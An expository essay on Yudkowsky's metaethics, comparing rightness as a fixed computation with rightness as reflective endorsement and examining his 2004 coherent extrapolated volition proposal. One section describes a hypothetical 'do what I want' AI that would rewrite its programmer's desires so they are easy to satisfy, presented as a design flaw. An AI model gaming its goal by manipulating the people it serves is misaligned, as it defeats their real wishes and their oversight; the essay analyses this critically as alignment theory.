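# Rightness as a computation and rightness as what we would endorse on reflection: must they coincide?

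## What are the two accounts of rightness, and what would it take for them to coincide?

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Two people who argue over whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient are doing ordinary ethics, which is about working out which acts are right. If one of them asks what sort of fact could settle the argument, or whether any such fact exists, they have moved into metaethics. They might agree about which acts are right and still disagree about what rightness is.

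One family of answers, reductionism, holds that moral facts are nothing over and above physical, psychological and logical facts. Actions can still be right on this view, just as objects are still hot even though physicists found that heat is the disordered motion of molecules. Reductionists hope for a similar result in morality, but they need to explain which facts rightness consists of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written down two such accounts. He took up the subject partly because he wanted to know what a very capable artificial intelligence should aim at. A programmer cannot just type in the word "right". She needs a question whose answer a machine could in principle compute, as *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* points out. That page is from Arbital, a wiki on which Yudkowsky wrote at length.

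### The two accounts

On the computational account, "right" names a fixed abstract function, the rightness function R, which takes an act and its circumstances and returns how right the act is. Arbital compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. If there are six, no apple carries a tag reading "6", but there would still be six if you miscounted or if nobody were looking. Rightness would be the output of the same general kind of function, only far more complicated. Yudkowsky's main statement of the view is his 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right*, where the function covers such matters as whether a child survived and whether people are happy.

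On the reflective account, an act is right when we would endorse it after idealised reflection (E, for reflective endorsement). If a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator and there is none, you might bring lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew what was there. You are estimating what she would want if she knew one more fact. Idealised reflection would give her more facts, more time to weigh arguments, and a better understanding of her own motives. An extrapolation procedure starts with a person's present mind and works out what she would endorse under those conditions. The result is her extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an advanced AI act on the extrapolated wishes of humankind where these agree.

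Suppose a woman wants revenge on a rival family but would change her mind after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. On the reflective account, her revenge is already wrong before that talk takes place. Both accounts therefore allow for moral error, which is a large part of what makes them similar. A person can misjudge what the computation R returns, much as she can miscount apples, and she can misjudge E, what she would think after hearing every argument. The accounts seem to differ in their subject, because E is about somebody's mind, while R is like a count of apples, which makes no reference to anyone's opinion of them.

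The Arbital page nevertheless treats the two as one, describing the function behind "right" as "analytically identical" to the result of extrapolating our present way of making decisions. (A statement is analytic when its truth follows from the meanings of its words, as with "every widow has lost a spouse".) In a companion page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky goes further and claims that we must identify rightness with extrapolated volition in this way, because no other stance gives consistent answers to the standard questions of metaethics.

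### Four strengths of agreement

Whether that is true depends on what the identity is supposed to amount to. Take one person at one moment, with her R and her E, and suppose that someone has settled on an extrapolation procedure. "R and E coincide" could then mean any of these:

1. *Actual agreement*: for every act that anyone ever performs, R counts the act as right exactly when she would endorse it on reflection.
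2. *Necessary agreement*: the same holds in every possible situation, including those that never arise.
3. *Agreement by meaning*: someone who understands the word "right" could work out from that understanding alone that R and E agree.
4. *Constitution*: an act is right because she would endorse it on reflection.

Establishing one of these does not establish another, though they are easy to confuse. In particular, evidence that the two accounts agree does not show that one constitutes the other. Some pairs that have nothing to do with morality show why.

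Suppose, as in a stock philosophical example, that every creature with a heart has kidneys and vice versa. We can still imagine a creature with only one of these organs, and having kidneys does not consist in having a heart. The actual agreement between R and E could be like this. Perhaps nobody has yet encountered the unusual cases in which they would differ.

Two accounts of rightness could agree in every possible case without the property described by one constituting the property described by the other. For example, any possible triangle on a flat surface has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles. But one property concerns lengths and the other concerns angles, and we have no more reason to say that the equal sides explain the equal angles than the reverse.

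To illustrate agreement by meaning, we can define a perfect adder as someone who never gets a sum wrong. It follows from the definition that 7 and 5 make 12 exactly when a perfect adder would answer 12. But she answers 12 because 7 and 5 make 12, not the other way round. Similarly, if "idealised" reflection simply means reflection that never gets morality wrong, then R and E agree by meaning, and E does not explain what rightness is.

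Conversely, an argument that reflective endorsement makes acts right would not by itself establish the Arbital claim, which is about what "right" means. A liquid is water because its molecules are H2O, but chemists could not have learned this just by thinking about the word "water". Similarly, a reductionist could hold that reflective endorsement makes acts right and deny that the meaning of "right" shows this.

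On Arbital's version of agreement by meaning, a person might have to think for a long time before seeing that R and E are identical. Even then, she would not know what is right, because nobody fully knows her own starting state of mind or has the computing power to complete the extrapolation. She would know from the meaning of "right" that R equals E, but not the value of either. For this reason the page classes its theory as closer to synthetic than to analytic reductionism, even though its opening definition uses the word "analytically".

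### Tracking and constituting

The difference between agreement and constitution appears in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro answers that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. This question remains even if the gods love all the pious things and nothing else. Euthyphro accepts that the gods love the pious because it is pious, and Socrates points out that Euthyphro has named something that happens to piety without saying what piety is.

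In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same question about what is right and what we would endorse on reflection. A procedure *tracks* rightness when it reliably finds out what is right, and what is right does not depend on the procedure. It *constitutes* rightness when an act is right because the procedure returns it. For example, an opinion poll tracks who is going to win an election, while the election itself constitutes the winner, since a candidate wins because of how people vote in it. A poll that matched the result every time would still only be tracking it.

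If reflection tracks rightness, it can be wrong, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to think it reliable. If it constitutes rightness, its end point cannot be mistaken, but its defenders face the awkward question of why this process should have that authority when a slightly different one does not.

One of Arbital's illustrations seems to describe tracking. In it, you ask a superintelligence how many grains of sand your brain would believe were on a beach if your brain knew everything the superintelligence knows and could think very fast. You would learn from its answer how many grains there are, but your brain would have played no part in determining that number. The page offers this as a model for rightness, and it also identifies what is right for a person with the result of the extrapolation. These claims fit together less well than they first appear to. Anyone can say what is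 being counted on the beach without mentioning a brain, so it is clear what the brain would be tracking, but nobody can fully say what rightness is without mentioning one. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky grants that no one can write down the computation she uses.

Saying that R and E are identical does not settle the direction of explanation either. Cicero and Tully were the same man, for example, but neither was Roman because the other was. Someone who identifies R with E and also wants to claim that E constitutes R must still argue that the endorsement explains the rightness.

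### Holding the word still

For the two accounts to agree necessarily, they must agree even in imagined situations where people's minds are different, so we need to know what our words pick out in those situations. A word *designates rigidly* when it picks out the same thing in every imagined situation, whatever speakers in that situation use the word for. The idea comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, and the standard example is the word "water". If the clear liquid in another planet's rivers were some other compound that the inhabitants called "water", it would not be water as we use the word, because our word stands for H2O even when we talk about their planet. The phrase "the liquid in the rivers" is not rigid, because it picks out H2O here and the other compound there. Our ancestors may well have attached the word "water" to H2O by pointing at rivers, but what attaches a word to a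 thing (its reference-fixing) need not be part of what the word means.

Suppose a person took a pill that made her want to kill. If E starts from the mind she would have after the pill, she would perhaps endorse killing on reflection. If E starts from the mind she actually has, and we apply its verdicts to the imagined case, she would not. R is a fixed function and does not change with the pill, so R and E disagree on the first reading and could agree everywhere only on the second. Yudkowsky takes the second reading. His two Arbital pages both tie rightness to the person's actual brain while denying that it would vary if her brain were different.

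This preserves the idea that wanting to kill would not make killing right. But necessary agreement of this kind is very weak evidence for constitution, since we can produce it almost at will by holding the actual world fixed. In the earlier example of the table with six apples, the phrase "the number of apples actually on this table" still refers to six when we imagine the table bare. Being equal to six and being equal to the number of apples actually on the table therefore agree in every possible situation, yet nobody would conclude that the apples make six the number it is.

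### When the texts appeared

Yudkowsky dated his proposal for AI to May 2004, and the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it. He posted the metaethics essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in summer 2008. "The Meaning of Right", which he introduced as the culmination of a long series, appeared at the end of July, followed by "Morality as Fixed Computation" on 8 August and "Mirrors and Paintings" on 23 August.

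Readers objected in the comments, and critics continued the dispute in their own posts for years. Much of it was about what the view actually was. In early 2011 people debated this under the title "What is Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-ethical theory?", and in October 2013 they discussed why readers had apparently failed to understand the essays. As late as May 2023, a commenter linked to *The Meaning of Right* under a post called "Morality is Accidental & Self-Congratulatory".

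The Arbital page on extrapolated volition, now on LessWrong as *normative extrapolated volition*, is undated. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a February 2025 announcement, dates the writing on Arbital to around 2015 to 2017, and *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says the project ended in 2017. The claim of analytic identity most likely dates from those years, but it could have been added later, since wiki pages can be edited and the companion page on coherent extrapolated volition shows an update from August 2023. If the dating is right, the page was written at least seven years after the 2008 essays and more than ten years after the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky could have changed his mind in that time, so the page's wording is weak evidence of what he meant in either of the earlier works.

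## What does it mean to call rightness a fixed computation?

The Arbital page is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky meant in 2008, so we rely on his essays from that summer. He opens *The Meaning of Right* by suggesting that someone who does not know what rightness is can instead ask how her brain comes to label things "right". Answering this cognitive science question does not yet tell her what is right, but Yudkowsky expects it to make the moral question easier.

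He starts with how rightness passes backward from an outcome to whatever brings it about. Suppose a train is bearing down on a child on the tracks, and flipping a switch will stop it. If flipping the switch is right, so is pulling a string that flips it, and so is pressing a button that pulls the string. Asking "why?" at each step leads from the button to the child's life, where the chain seems to end. You could reply that the child might grow up to be a great scientist, but then someone can ask why that matters. A general rule, such as "it is better for any child to live than to die", invites the same question. If rightness always comes from other rightness, it is hard to see how anything came to be right in the first place.

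Yudkowsky now thinks he was wrong to take this kind of puzzle as a sign that he might know nothing about morality. Someone who knew nothing about morality would have no grounds for rejecting the rule "do whatever Emperor Ming says", so anyone who rejects it is already using some standard. He therefore needs to explain what this standard is, and how judgements that rely on it can be true when a physicist who examined the train and the tracks would find no rightness there.

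### Properties that take some computing

Suppose your brain automatically tagged every group of objects with the remainder after dividing their number by 5. For 17 objects the remainder is 2, since 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. You might not know how to count, but you would see that a group of 17 things resembled a group of 2 things in a certain way, and you would have five words for the five possible remainders.

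A group of 17 objects has remainder 2 on division by 5, not 3, whoever looks at it, even though the remainder isn't an extra physical attribute like electric charge. You could also make discoveries about remainders. For example, you might notice that groups with remainder 7 on division by 10 always have remainder 2 on division by 5, and someone who knew arithmetic could prove it, because 10k + 7 = 5(2k + 1) + 2.

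Yudkowsky concludes that a property can have definite values, which people can get right or wrong, without being a basic ingredient of the world. There only has to be a stable way to compute it, even if the people who use the property can't describe how. This is fair for remainders, but remainders do not give anyone a reason to act. His next example connects a computed property with action.

Imagine a simple machine that tries to save a child's life by searching a model of its surroundings in two directions. It works forward from the movements it can make, labeling the situations it could reach, and backward from situations in which the child lives, labeling the situations that lead to them. When the labels meet, the machine has found a path from a movement to the child's survival, and it carries out the movements on that path. The backward label might be a single bit in the machine's memory,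 but it stands for the property of leading to the child's survival.

Suppose jumping in the air would save the child. Yudkowsky splits this fact into an empirical part and a logical part. The empirical part is that the world is arranged so that a jump leads to a rescue. Given this arrangement, it is a logical truth that the procedure of tracing back from the child's survival labels the jump. You could not always discover this by watching for jumps and rescues, because jumping would have this property even if the machine never jumped and saved the child by stomping its left foot instead.

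On Yudkowsky's account, humans do similar labelling, and the sense that we *should* do something is how this labelling feels from the inside. We can say what the machine's label stands for in a few words, but the human label stands for the far larger function R, so writing it out in place of "should" would produce an enormous sentence.

### Why call it a computation?

Two weeks later, Yudkowsky complained in *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (August 2008) that some readers heard the word "computation" and thought of Microsoft Word, so he tried again with pebbles. If you see that a rectangle of pebbles has 19 along one side and 103 along the other, you can go home and work out, without looking again, that it contains 1,957. Similarly, a person might watch someone whip a slave and think nothing of it, then go home, imagine being the slave, and conclude that slavery is wrong. She learned nothing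 new about the outside world after she left, but worked out the answer from what she already had.

Two people can think about a moral question separately and reach the same answer, just as two calculators with different circuits can agree on 19 × 103. People can also make mistakes, as a calculator does if a cosmic ray hits it and it displays 1,959. The calculator is still obeying the laws of physics, but we call its answer wrong because it departs from multiplication, an idealised process that no physical device carries out perfectly.

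One commenter pointed out that if you doubt your calculators, you can check a sum by counting pebbles, but you can check a moral judgement only by consulting more calculators, in this case other people. It is therefore unclear how you would find out if nine in ten of them made the same mistake. Yudkowsky's essay contains a partial answer. He thinks arithmetic questions have answers even when they concern sequences of numbers that would need more pebbles than the universe could hold. But mathematicians can state the rule for such a sequence, and nobody can state the rule for morality. So even if there is an idealised process behind a person's judgements, it is much harder to say which process it is.

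### One-place and two-place functions

If each of us carries the computation in our brain, rightness might seem to depend on who is judging. Yudkowsky's answer builds on an essay he wrote a month earlier, *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (June 2008), about the word "sexy". Old science-fiction magazine covers showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. An imaginary cover artist, Fred, sees nothing odd in this, because he thinks anyone can see the woman is sexier than a monster.

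We could correct Fred by telling him that sexiness is a *two-place* function, which takes as inputs both an admirer and whoever is being admired. Yudkowsky thinks it is just as good to say that Fred and the monster use different *one-place* functions, each of which takes only the person or creature admired. He calls Fred's function Sexiness_20934 and the monster's Sexiness_72546. The woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, while a slime mould scores 3 on the monster's. Fred and the monster can agree about all of these numbers. A full description of Fred's function would include curves and skin texture but not Fred, although it is a fact about Fred that he uses it.

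These two corrections are compatible, because giving a two-place function just one of its inputs produces a one-place function. Giving addition the number 2, for instance, produces a function that adds 2 to anything, turning 3 into 5. Programmers call this *currying*. In the same way, giving two-place sexiness the admirer Fred produces Sexiness_20934.

*The Meaning of Right* treats "right" as a one-place word. The computation is "fixed" because when Yudkowsky calls an act right, he means that it meets one particular standard, whoever is acting or judging. Facts about his brain explain why he uses this standard, but the standard itself concerns things like death, happiness and freedom.

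### The murder pill

*The Meaning of Right* describes a pill that makes a person want to kill. Suppose someone slips it to you. If rightness were a two-place function of a person and an act, killing might become right for you once the pill took effect. But you now use "right" for a one-place function, and the pill changes none of its inputs. Your victims would still die, and they would still have wanted to live, so killing would still be wrong. You might do it anyway, but Yudkowsky would say that something other than morality was then controlling your actions.

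A person's state of mind can still affect what is right on this view. In *Does Your Morality Care What You Think?*, an earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character called Obert has to explain why wanting an anchovy pizza can make it right to eat one when wanting to kill cannot make it right to kill. He replies that it is generally good for people to enjoy their food, so a change in your tastes changes the consequences of your dinner. A one-place function can account for this if your tastes are part of the situation it evaluates.

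Obert's opponent, Subhan, raises a more serious difficulty. When you imagine coming to believe that killing is right, you judge the imagined case with the brain you have now, so killing still seems wrong to you. This could explain why morality feels independent of us even if it is not. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says that the brain he is judging with is not the whole explanation, because his word "right" refers to a function that does not take anyone's brain as an input.

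That does guarantee the verdict on the pill, but people with very different values could reach a matching one the same way. After taking the pill, you would presumably use "right" to mean a different function. You could then say truly, in your new sense of the word, that killing would still be right even if someone slipped you the antidote. So the example shows how a standard can stay the same when a person's wishes change, but it gives no neutral reason to prefer the standard you started with.

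Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He says that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind, and that a machine that only wanted to maximise the number of paperclips would be unmoved. He is more hopeful about persuading humans, because they share most of their psychology. Even so, he thinks that if three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having it all, fairness still means a third each.

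When Yudkowsky restated his view ten days later in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (August 2008), a commenter called it moral relativism because one function can be more correct than another only by the functions' own standards. Another disagreed, arguing that a relativist could not condemn the paperclip machine, whereas someone with Yudkowsky's view can. Both described the view accurately, since it lets us condemn the machine, but only by a standard the machine has no reason to care about.

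### Moore's open question

Anyone who claims to have found out what "right" or "good" stands for has to deal with an argument from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant". A person who understands both words can still ask, "I know it's pleasant, but is it good?" But it would make no sense for her to ask, "I know he's a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" Moore thought the first question would stay open whichever natural property replaced pleasantness, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

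As it stands, Moore's argument may assume its conclusion, because somebody who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. Michael Ridge explains how to avoid this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*. Moore's defenders need only claim that the question *seems* open to people who understand the words, and that the best explanation is that it is open. A reductionist must then give a better explanation of why it seems open.

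Yudkowsky replies by replacing "good" in the question "Why is happiness good?" with what it stands for. The result is roughly "Why does happiness match {happiness + survival + justice + individuality + …}?" He thinks we compute the answer so quickly that there hardly seems to be anything to explain, as if someone had asked why 4 = 4. Asking why a particular rescue was right is more like asking why 2 + 2 = 4, because you might have to find out whether the child survived or work through a complicated argument.

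A critic might ask why the whole function is right. Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big function" are like two pointers to the same computation in your brain. If you could write out in full what each points to, you would be asking why A = A.

The comparison with 4 = 4 may explain why we find it hard to give a deeper reason for valuing happiness. But it does not explain what Moore noticed, because nobody thinks it an open question whether 4 equals 4. Yudkowsky offers a better explanation elsewhere in the essay, where he points out that one part of rightness can outweigh any other. He would not think it right to drag the child off the tracks if this somehow left everyone on Earth unable to love. So whenever someone proposes a short definition of "good", we can think of a case in which it gives the wrong answer. People may then infer that goodness is something beyond all these values,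 when it could be all of them together.

That accounts for the short definitions, but nobody has seen the complete function, so nobody knows whether the question would still seem open if we could read it. Ridge describes a similar defence of reductionism that compares morality to grammar. People can follow a grammatical rule all their lives and not recognise it when they see it stated, so it may seem to them an open question whether breaking it is ungrammatical. One reply is that people who agree about everything else still seem to have far more room to disagree about morality than about grammar.

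McPherson (2015) says in *Open question argument* that the most influential modern defences of Moore focus on the role ethical concepts play when we decide what to do. Suppose a woman had a printout of her function and could see that it favoured pressing the button. It seems that she could still wonder whether to press it. Yudkowsky can reply that her sense of rightness moves her to act because it is part of how she makes plans. The printout doesn't move her until she recognises that it describes her own standard. He adds that she would have to use her sense of rightness to assess the printout, so if she rejected it, presumably either she or the printer would have made a mistake.

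### The two calculators

*Morality as Fixed Computation* was Yudkowsky's second attempt to explain himself, after the philosopher Toby Ord had offered a summary of his view that he rejected. This time he started from a problem in designing artificial intelligence, which was closer to how he had arrived at the view himself. A programmer builds an AI to follow the principle "Do what I want". Suppose that this works well enough for the AI to score possible states of the world as follows:

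| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Weakly wants X | 20 units of X | +20 |
| Strongly wants Y | 20 units of X | 0 |
| Weakly wants X | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Strongly wants Y | 30 units of Y | +60 |

Suppose the AI's score is the amount of the thing she wants multiplied by the strength of her desire, with a weak desire counting as 1 and a strong one as 2. She starts out weakly wanting X, which is hard to obtain. The AI could score 20 by providing 20 units of X, but it could score 60 by altering her brain so that she strongly wanted Y and then making 30 units of Y. If Y were something like iron atoms, the AI would keep turning the world into iron and would still be following its instructions.

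Yudkowsky compares the "do what I want" AI to an odd calculator. When you press "2", "+" and "3" on an ordinary calculator, it is meant to compute 2 + 3, and it is wrong if it displays 17. The odd calculator is meant to compute whatever it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so any answer it displays is correct, whether 5 or 17. The AI has the same flaw, because whatever the programmer ends up wanting becomes the right thing for it to have made. Yudkowsky thinks that people are like the ordinary calculator, since we do not look forward to a future in which someone has altered us to want something easy to provide and then given us plenty of it.

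He argues that the obvious ways to fix the AI fail. If the programmer limits the scores, the AI can still do better by making her want something it can almost certainly provide. If she forbids it to change her in any way, it cannot talk to her, because conversation changes people. If she rules out particular ways of changing her, it can look for others.

One reader suggested tying the AI's goal to what people wanted before anyone switched it on, a repair Yudkowsky had not considered in the essay. This seems to solve the problem in the table, since the AI would gain nothing by altering the programmer. It also resembles Yudkowsky's treatment of the murder pill, where he keeps the standard a person had before taking it. But the AI would still aim at what the programmer happened to want on a certain day, which could have been wrong, since Yudkowsky holds that merely wanting something never makes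 it right.

Another commenter doubted that people are as much like the ordinary calculator as he claims. Some people study ascetic philosophies to want less, and many of us would gladly take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. A third commenter replied that these people change only what they want as a means, not what they ultimately care about. This seems right about the juice, because you would take the pill for pleasure and health, which you already valued. It is less convincing about an ascetic who ends up caring about entirely different things.

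We still need a way to build a better AI when nobody can write down R. Yudkowsky imagines an ordinary calculator that wants help with its sum but cannot read its own circuits. It could ask a second machine to work out from the circuits which sum they are set up to do, and then do it. But it should not reward the machine for answering whatever sum the circuits contain at the time, because the machine could then rewire them to contain an easier one. Similarly, an AI might examine a person's brain to find out which function she means by "right", but changing her brain afterwards should not change what the AI is trying to do.

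### The arguments inside the function

So far, R seems to be about the world and E about somebody's mind. Predicting what a person would endorse on reflection sounds like what the odd calculator does.

But in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says that R contains more than his present values. It also "includes the specification of those moral arguments" that would sway him if he heard them, and what counts as an argument is itself part of R. He can therefore treat his present values as an approximation to the ones he would have after hearing every argument, insofar as such an end point makes sense.

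He repeats this idea in the August essays. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he calls rightness "a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework", because arguments can change what we ultimately value and even what we accept as a moral argument. But all these changes grow out of one starting point. In *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, he describes morality as a process that includes instructions for changing itself.

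Yudkowsky has a good reason for including the arguments, because he wants to be able to say that people who kept slaves were making a moral mistake. If R contained only the values a slaveholder already had, keeping slaves might well be right by her own function. If R also covers the arguments that would move her, she could be mistaken in much the same way as someone who has not finished a long multiplication.

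R is still a one-place function, because we could in principle describe how a certain mind responds to arguments without saying whose mind it is, just as we could describe Fred's taste without mentioning Fred. The murder pill would still make no difference, because the description would be of the mind you had before you took it. But we could no longer work out what is right just by looking at deaths, happiness and freedom. We would also have to work out which arguments would persuade a mind with this starting point, and what it would value after hearing them. An extrapolation procedure does almost exactly the same thing to find E. Part of what R computes is now what somebody would come to think, although R still differs from the odd calculator in that it has a fixed starting point and cannot make just any answer correct.

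## What does coherent extrapolated volition specify, and was it offered as a definition of morality?

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that rightness includes the arguments that would sway him, but he did not say how he would come to hear them. He had described such a process more fully in 2004, in the paper that introduced coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but there he was asking a more practical question. He wanted to know what goal would be good to give a very powerful AI, supposing its programmer already knew how to make it pursue any goal she chose. He considered choosing the goal an easier problem than building such an AI without killing everyone.

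### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks you for that box, but you know the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is to take box A and his *volition* is for box B.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing over box A doesn't seem like helping Fred. Fred would be happier if he opened box B, and if he opens box A, he will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons all favour box B, but they can conflict in other cases. A drug that made a woman forget her ambitions might leave her happy and free of regret, even though she would have refused it if she had known what it did. CEV relies mostly on what people would choose if they knew more.

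Fred's volition is harder to work out if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is how to program one. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. But some of today's Fred's wishes are still relevant. For example, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

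An AI would run the extrapolation procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic", on a detailed model of Fred's mind. He warns that calling something an extrapolation procedure does not make it one. For example, Fred would presumably object to a procedure that replaced him with a potted plant and read his wishes from the movement of its leaves.

### The four conditions

CEV is what we would wish for under four conditions, which Yudkowsky states in what he calls "poetic terms". The simplest is that we *knew more*, which would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes.

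The next condition is that we *thought faster*, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Suppose you plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, you might find and prefer a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

We would also be *more the people we wished we were*, so the procedure can discount some of our desires as well as correct our beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind might find that he just hates Steve and made up that reason. It might also find that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. This depends on Fred's hope of becoming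 a better person, so the result might be different for a man who was content to hate.

Finally, we would have *grown up farther together*. People learn from each other, and Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. He also wants to include the social influences that make people nicer. Including those already seems to involve a view about which influences are good, and any choice of idealising conditions faces the same difficulty.

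### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation of someone's volition might give no clear answer, or one that seems bizarre to that person. Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of these problems and expects to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* measures how unpredictable the result is. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it better than that. *Muddle* measures how far your wishes contradict each other, as they would if you wanted a banana only when you didn't have one.

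*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a lot of education and argument, but the result would then seem obvious. At a long distance, you would find the result incomprehensible. Fred's preference for box B is a short-distance extrapolation, while sparing Steve is a medium-distance one.

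Yudkowsky thinks that people trying to help their friends should normally extrapolate only a short distance from what those friends want now. In his view, if Fred has heard your argument and still disagrees, you should accept Fred's decision, because people are bad at predicting each other and too ready to interfere for someone else's good. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to an AI, and he lets it extrapolate further.

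### Combining everyone's wishes

CEV applies this procedure to all living humans and looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement between their extrapolated volitions without strong opposition. Yudkowsky considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a mild, muddled preference shared by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

Yudkowsky expects some disagreements to disappear when people learn more facts and think more carefully. He also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel, because hostile groups want opposite things, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This gives some hope of agreement but doesn't establish it, because people who love everyone could still disagree about what is good for everyone. He accepts that humankind might turn out to "want" nothing under this definition. In that case, he thinks the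 AI should stop safely instead of forcing an answer, though he would let the programmers try another reasonable definition.

Yudkowsky's original rules require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so an AI following them will make fewer drastic changes based on doubtful predictions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

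Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused designing a first step with designing what he called a "Nice Place to Live". Rules that require broad agreement might suit the second project, but in a first step they could make mistakes very hard to correct, because even dropping the requirement to compromise would take a compromise. He therefore moved the rules about coherence and influence to the second project, and kept them in the first step only if they did not make the system too hard to change. He left both versions in the paper, along with a remark that it was "already obsolete".

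### A procedure that can replace itself

Two more clauses let people's wishes shape the procedure itself. The AI should extrapolate people's volitions as they would wish, so it would check whether Fred wants his hatred to count before working out what he wants overall. It should also interpret the result as they would wish, which Yudkowsky takes to mean that the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

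For this reason he calls CEV an "initial dynamic". People's extrapolated volitions might choose a different AI, a constitution, a legislature, or no such system. The programmers therefore don't need to find the best procedure, only one that works well enough to find out which procedure people would prefer.

The procedure needs some starting point. One reader suggested that the wisest people's wishes might be a better guide than everyone's, and Yudkowsky asked how the procedure would identify the wise. It can start with what you would mean by "wise" if you knew more and thought faster, then use that definition in the next round. It can't start with what you would mean by "wise" if you were wiser, because "wiser" hasn't been defined yet.

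Yudkowsky objects to extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish, though this might seem fairer. A collective procedure could lead to a switch to an individual one, but not the other way round, so starting with an individual procedure would lock in the programmers' mistakes. He also worries that if an AI extrapolated a six-month-old's mind without regard to anybody else's wishes, it might not find any wish to grow into an ordinary human being.

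### Did the 2004 paper define morality?

The paper ends with answers to readers' questions, where Yudkowsky says that "a CEV has no moral authority" unless someone is foolish enough to treat it as a god. He says he would have no obligation to change his mind if its conclusions differed from his. The extrapolation might have turned up reasons he had missed, but it might also have gone wrong.

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had proposed CEV because he thought he ought to want whatever everyone else wants. He said no, and objected that if each person wanted only what the others wanted, nobody would want anything in particular. He has his own moral philosophy, which might or might not pay attention to people's extrapolated volitions, and he would refuse to help people get some things even if their volitions agreed on them. He proposed CEV as a way "not to be a jerk" to the rest of humankind.

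The longest exchange is with a reader who found that he was a libertarian and disliked the idea of a majority's volition coercing a minority. Yudkowsky attributed this discomfort to a belief that some rights hold whatever anyone thinks of them. He replied that an AI could learn about these rights only from people who believe in them, because nobody has recorded them anywhere else. His reply is about where an AI could learn about rights, and leaves open whether those rights depend on people's beliefs.

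He also said that if libertarianism is correct, he is "in fact wrong" to design a procedure that allows coercion. If "correct" just meant "endorsed by CEV", a CEV that approved of coercion would prove libertarianism false, so he would have no reason to worry. He predicted that if he tried to write down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, so he preferred to leave the list to CEV, although he thought CEV could make mistakes too. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not alter its plans.

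Yudkowsky allowed for one kind of objective morality. If some moral argument is so clearly right that every open-minded person who hears it must accept it, then people would also accept it once their volitions were extrapolated, and CEV would put it into effect. He doubted that such an argument exists, but wanted the procedure to work if it did. This provision doesn't cover a moral truth that people would never accept, or one they would accept but not want to follow.

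The paper comes closest to defining morality when Yudkowsky describes his own search for what to care about. He writes that all he can do is take the answer he would give under the four conditions "and call it the right answer". This remark is about his own volition, so it is compatible with his denial that the collective result has moral authority. It could be an early version of the claim that rightness for a person is her extrapolated volition, or it could be a practical policy for someone who has no better way to find the answer.

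In the same passage, Yudkowsky says that we cannot get an answer from our volitions if asking them is the only method we know. Suppose you wonder whether eating meat is wrong and ask your idealised self, who asks what her own idealised self would think, and so on, so that nobody ever considers the animals. At some point, someone has to think about the question itself, and Yudkowsky says he wants CEV to extrapolate that thinking.

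### One page for the AI and another for morality

Yudkowsky later gave extrapolated volition and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) separate pages on Arbital. The page on extrapolated volition opens with a note that it concerns a moral theory, and it sends readers elsewhere for CEV, the proposal about AI. He offers the moral theory, not CEV, as an account of what "right" means. The theory concerns one person at one moment, while CEV concerns whatever most living humans would agree on.

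This difference matters because Yudkowsky doubts that all humans have the same moral question built into them. If Alice's and Bob's extrapolated volitions differ, then Alice and Bob mean different things by "right", and CEV cannot match both. The moral theory could therefore be true even if CEV does not always do what is right in Alice's sense or in Bob's.

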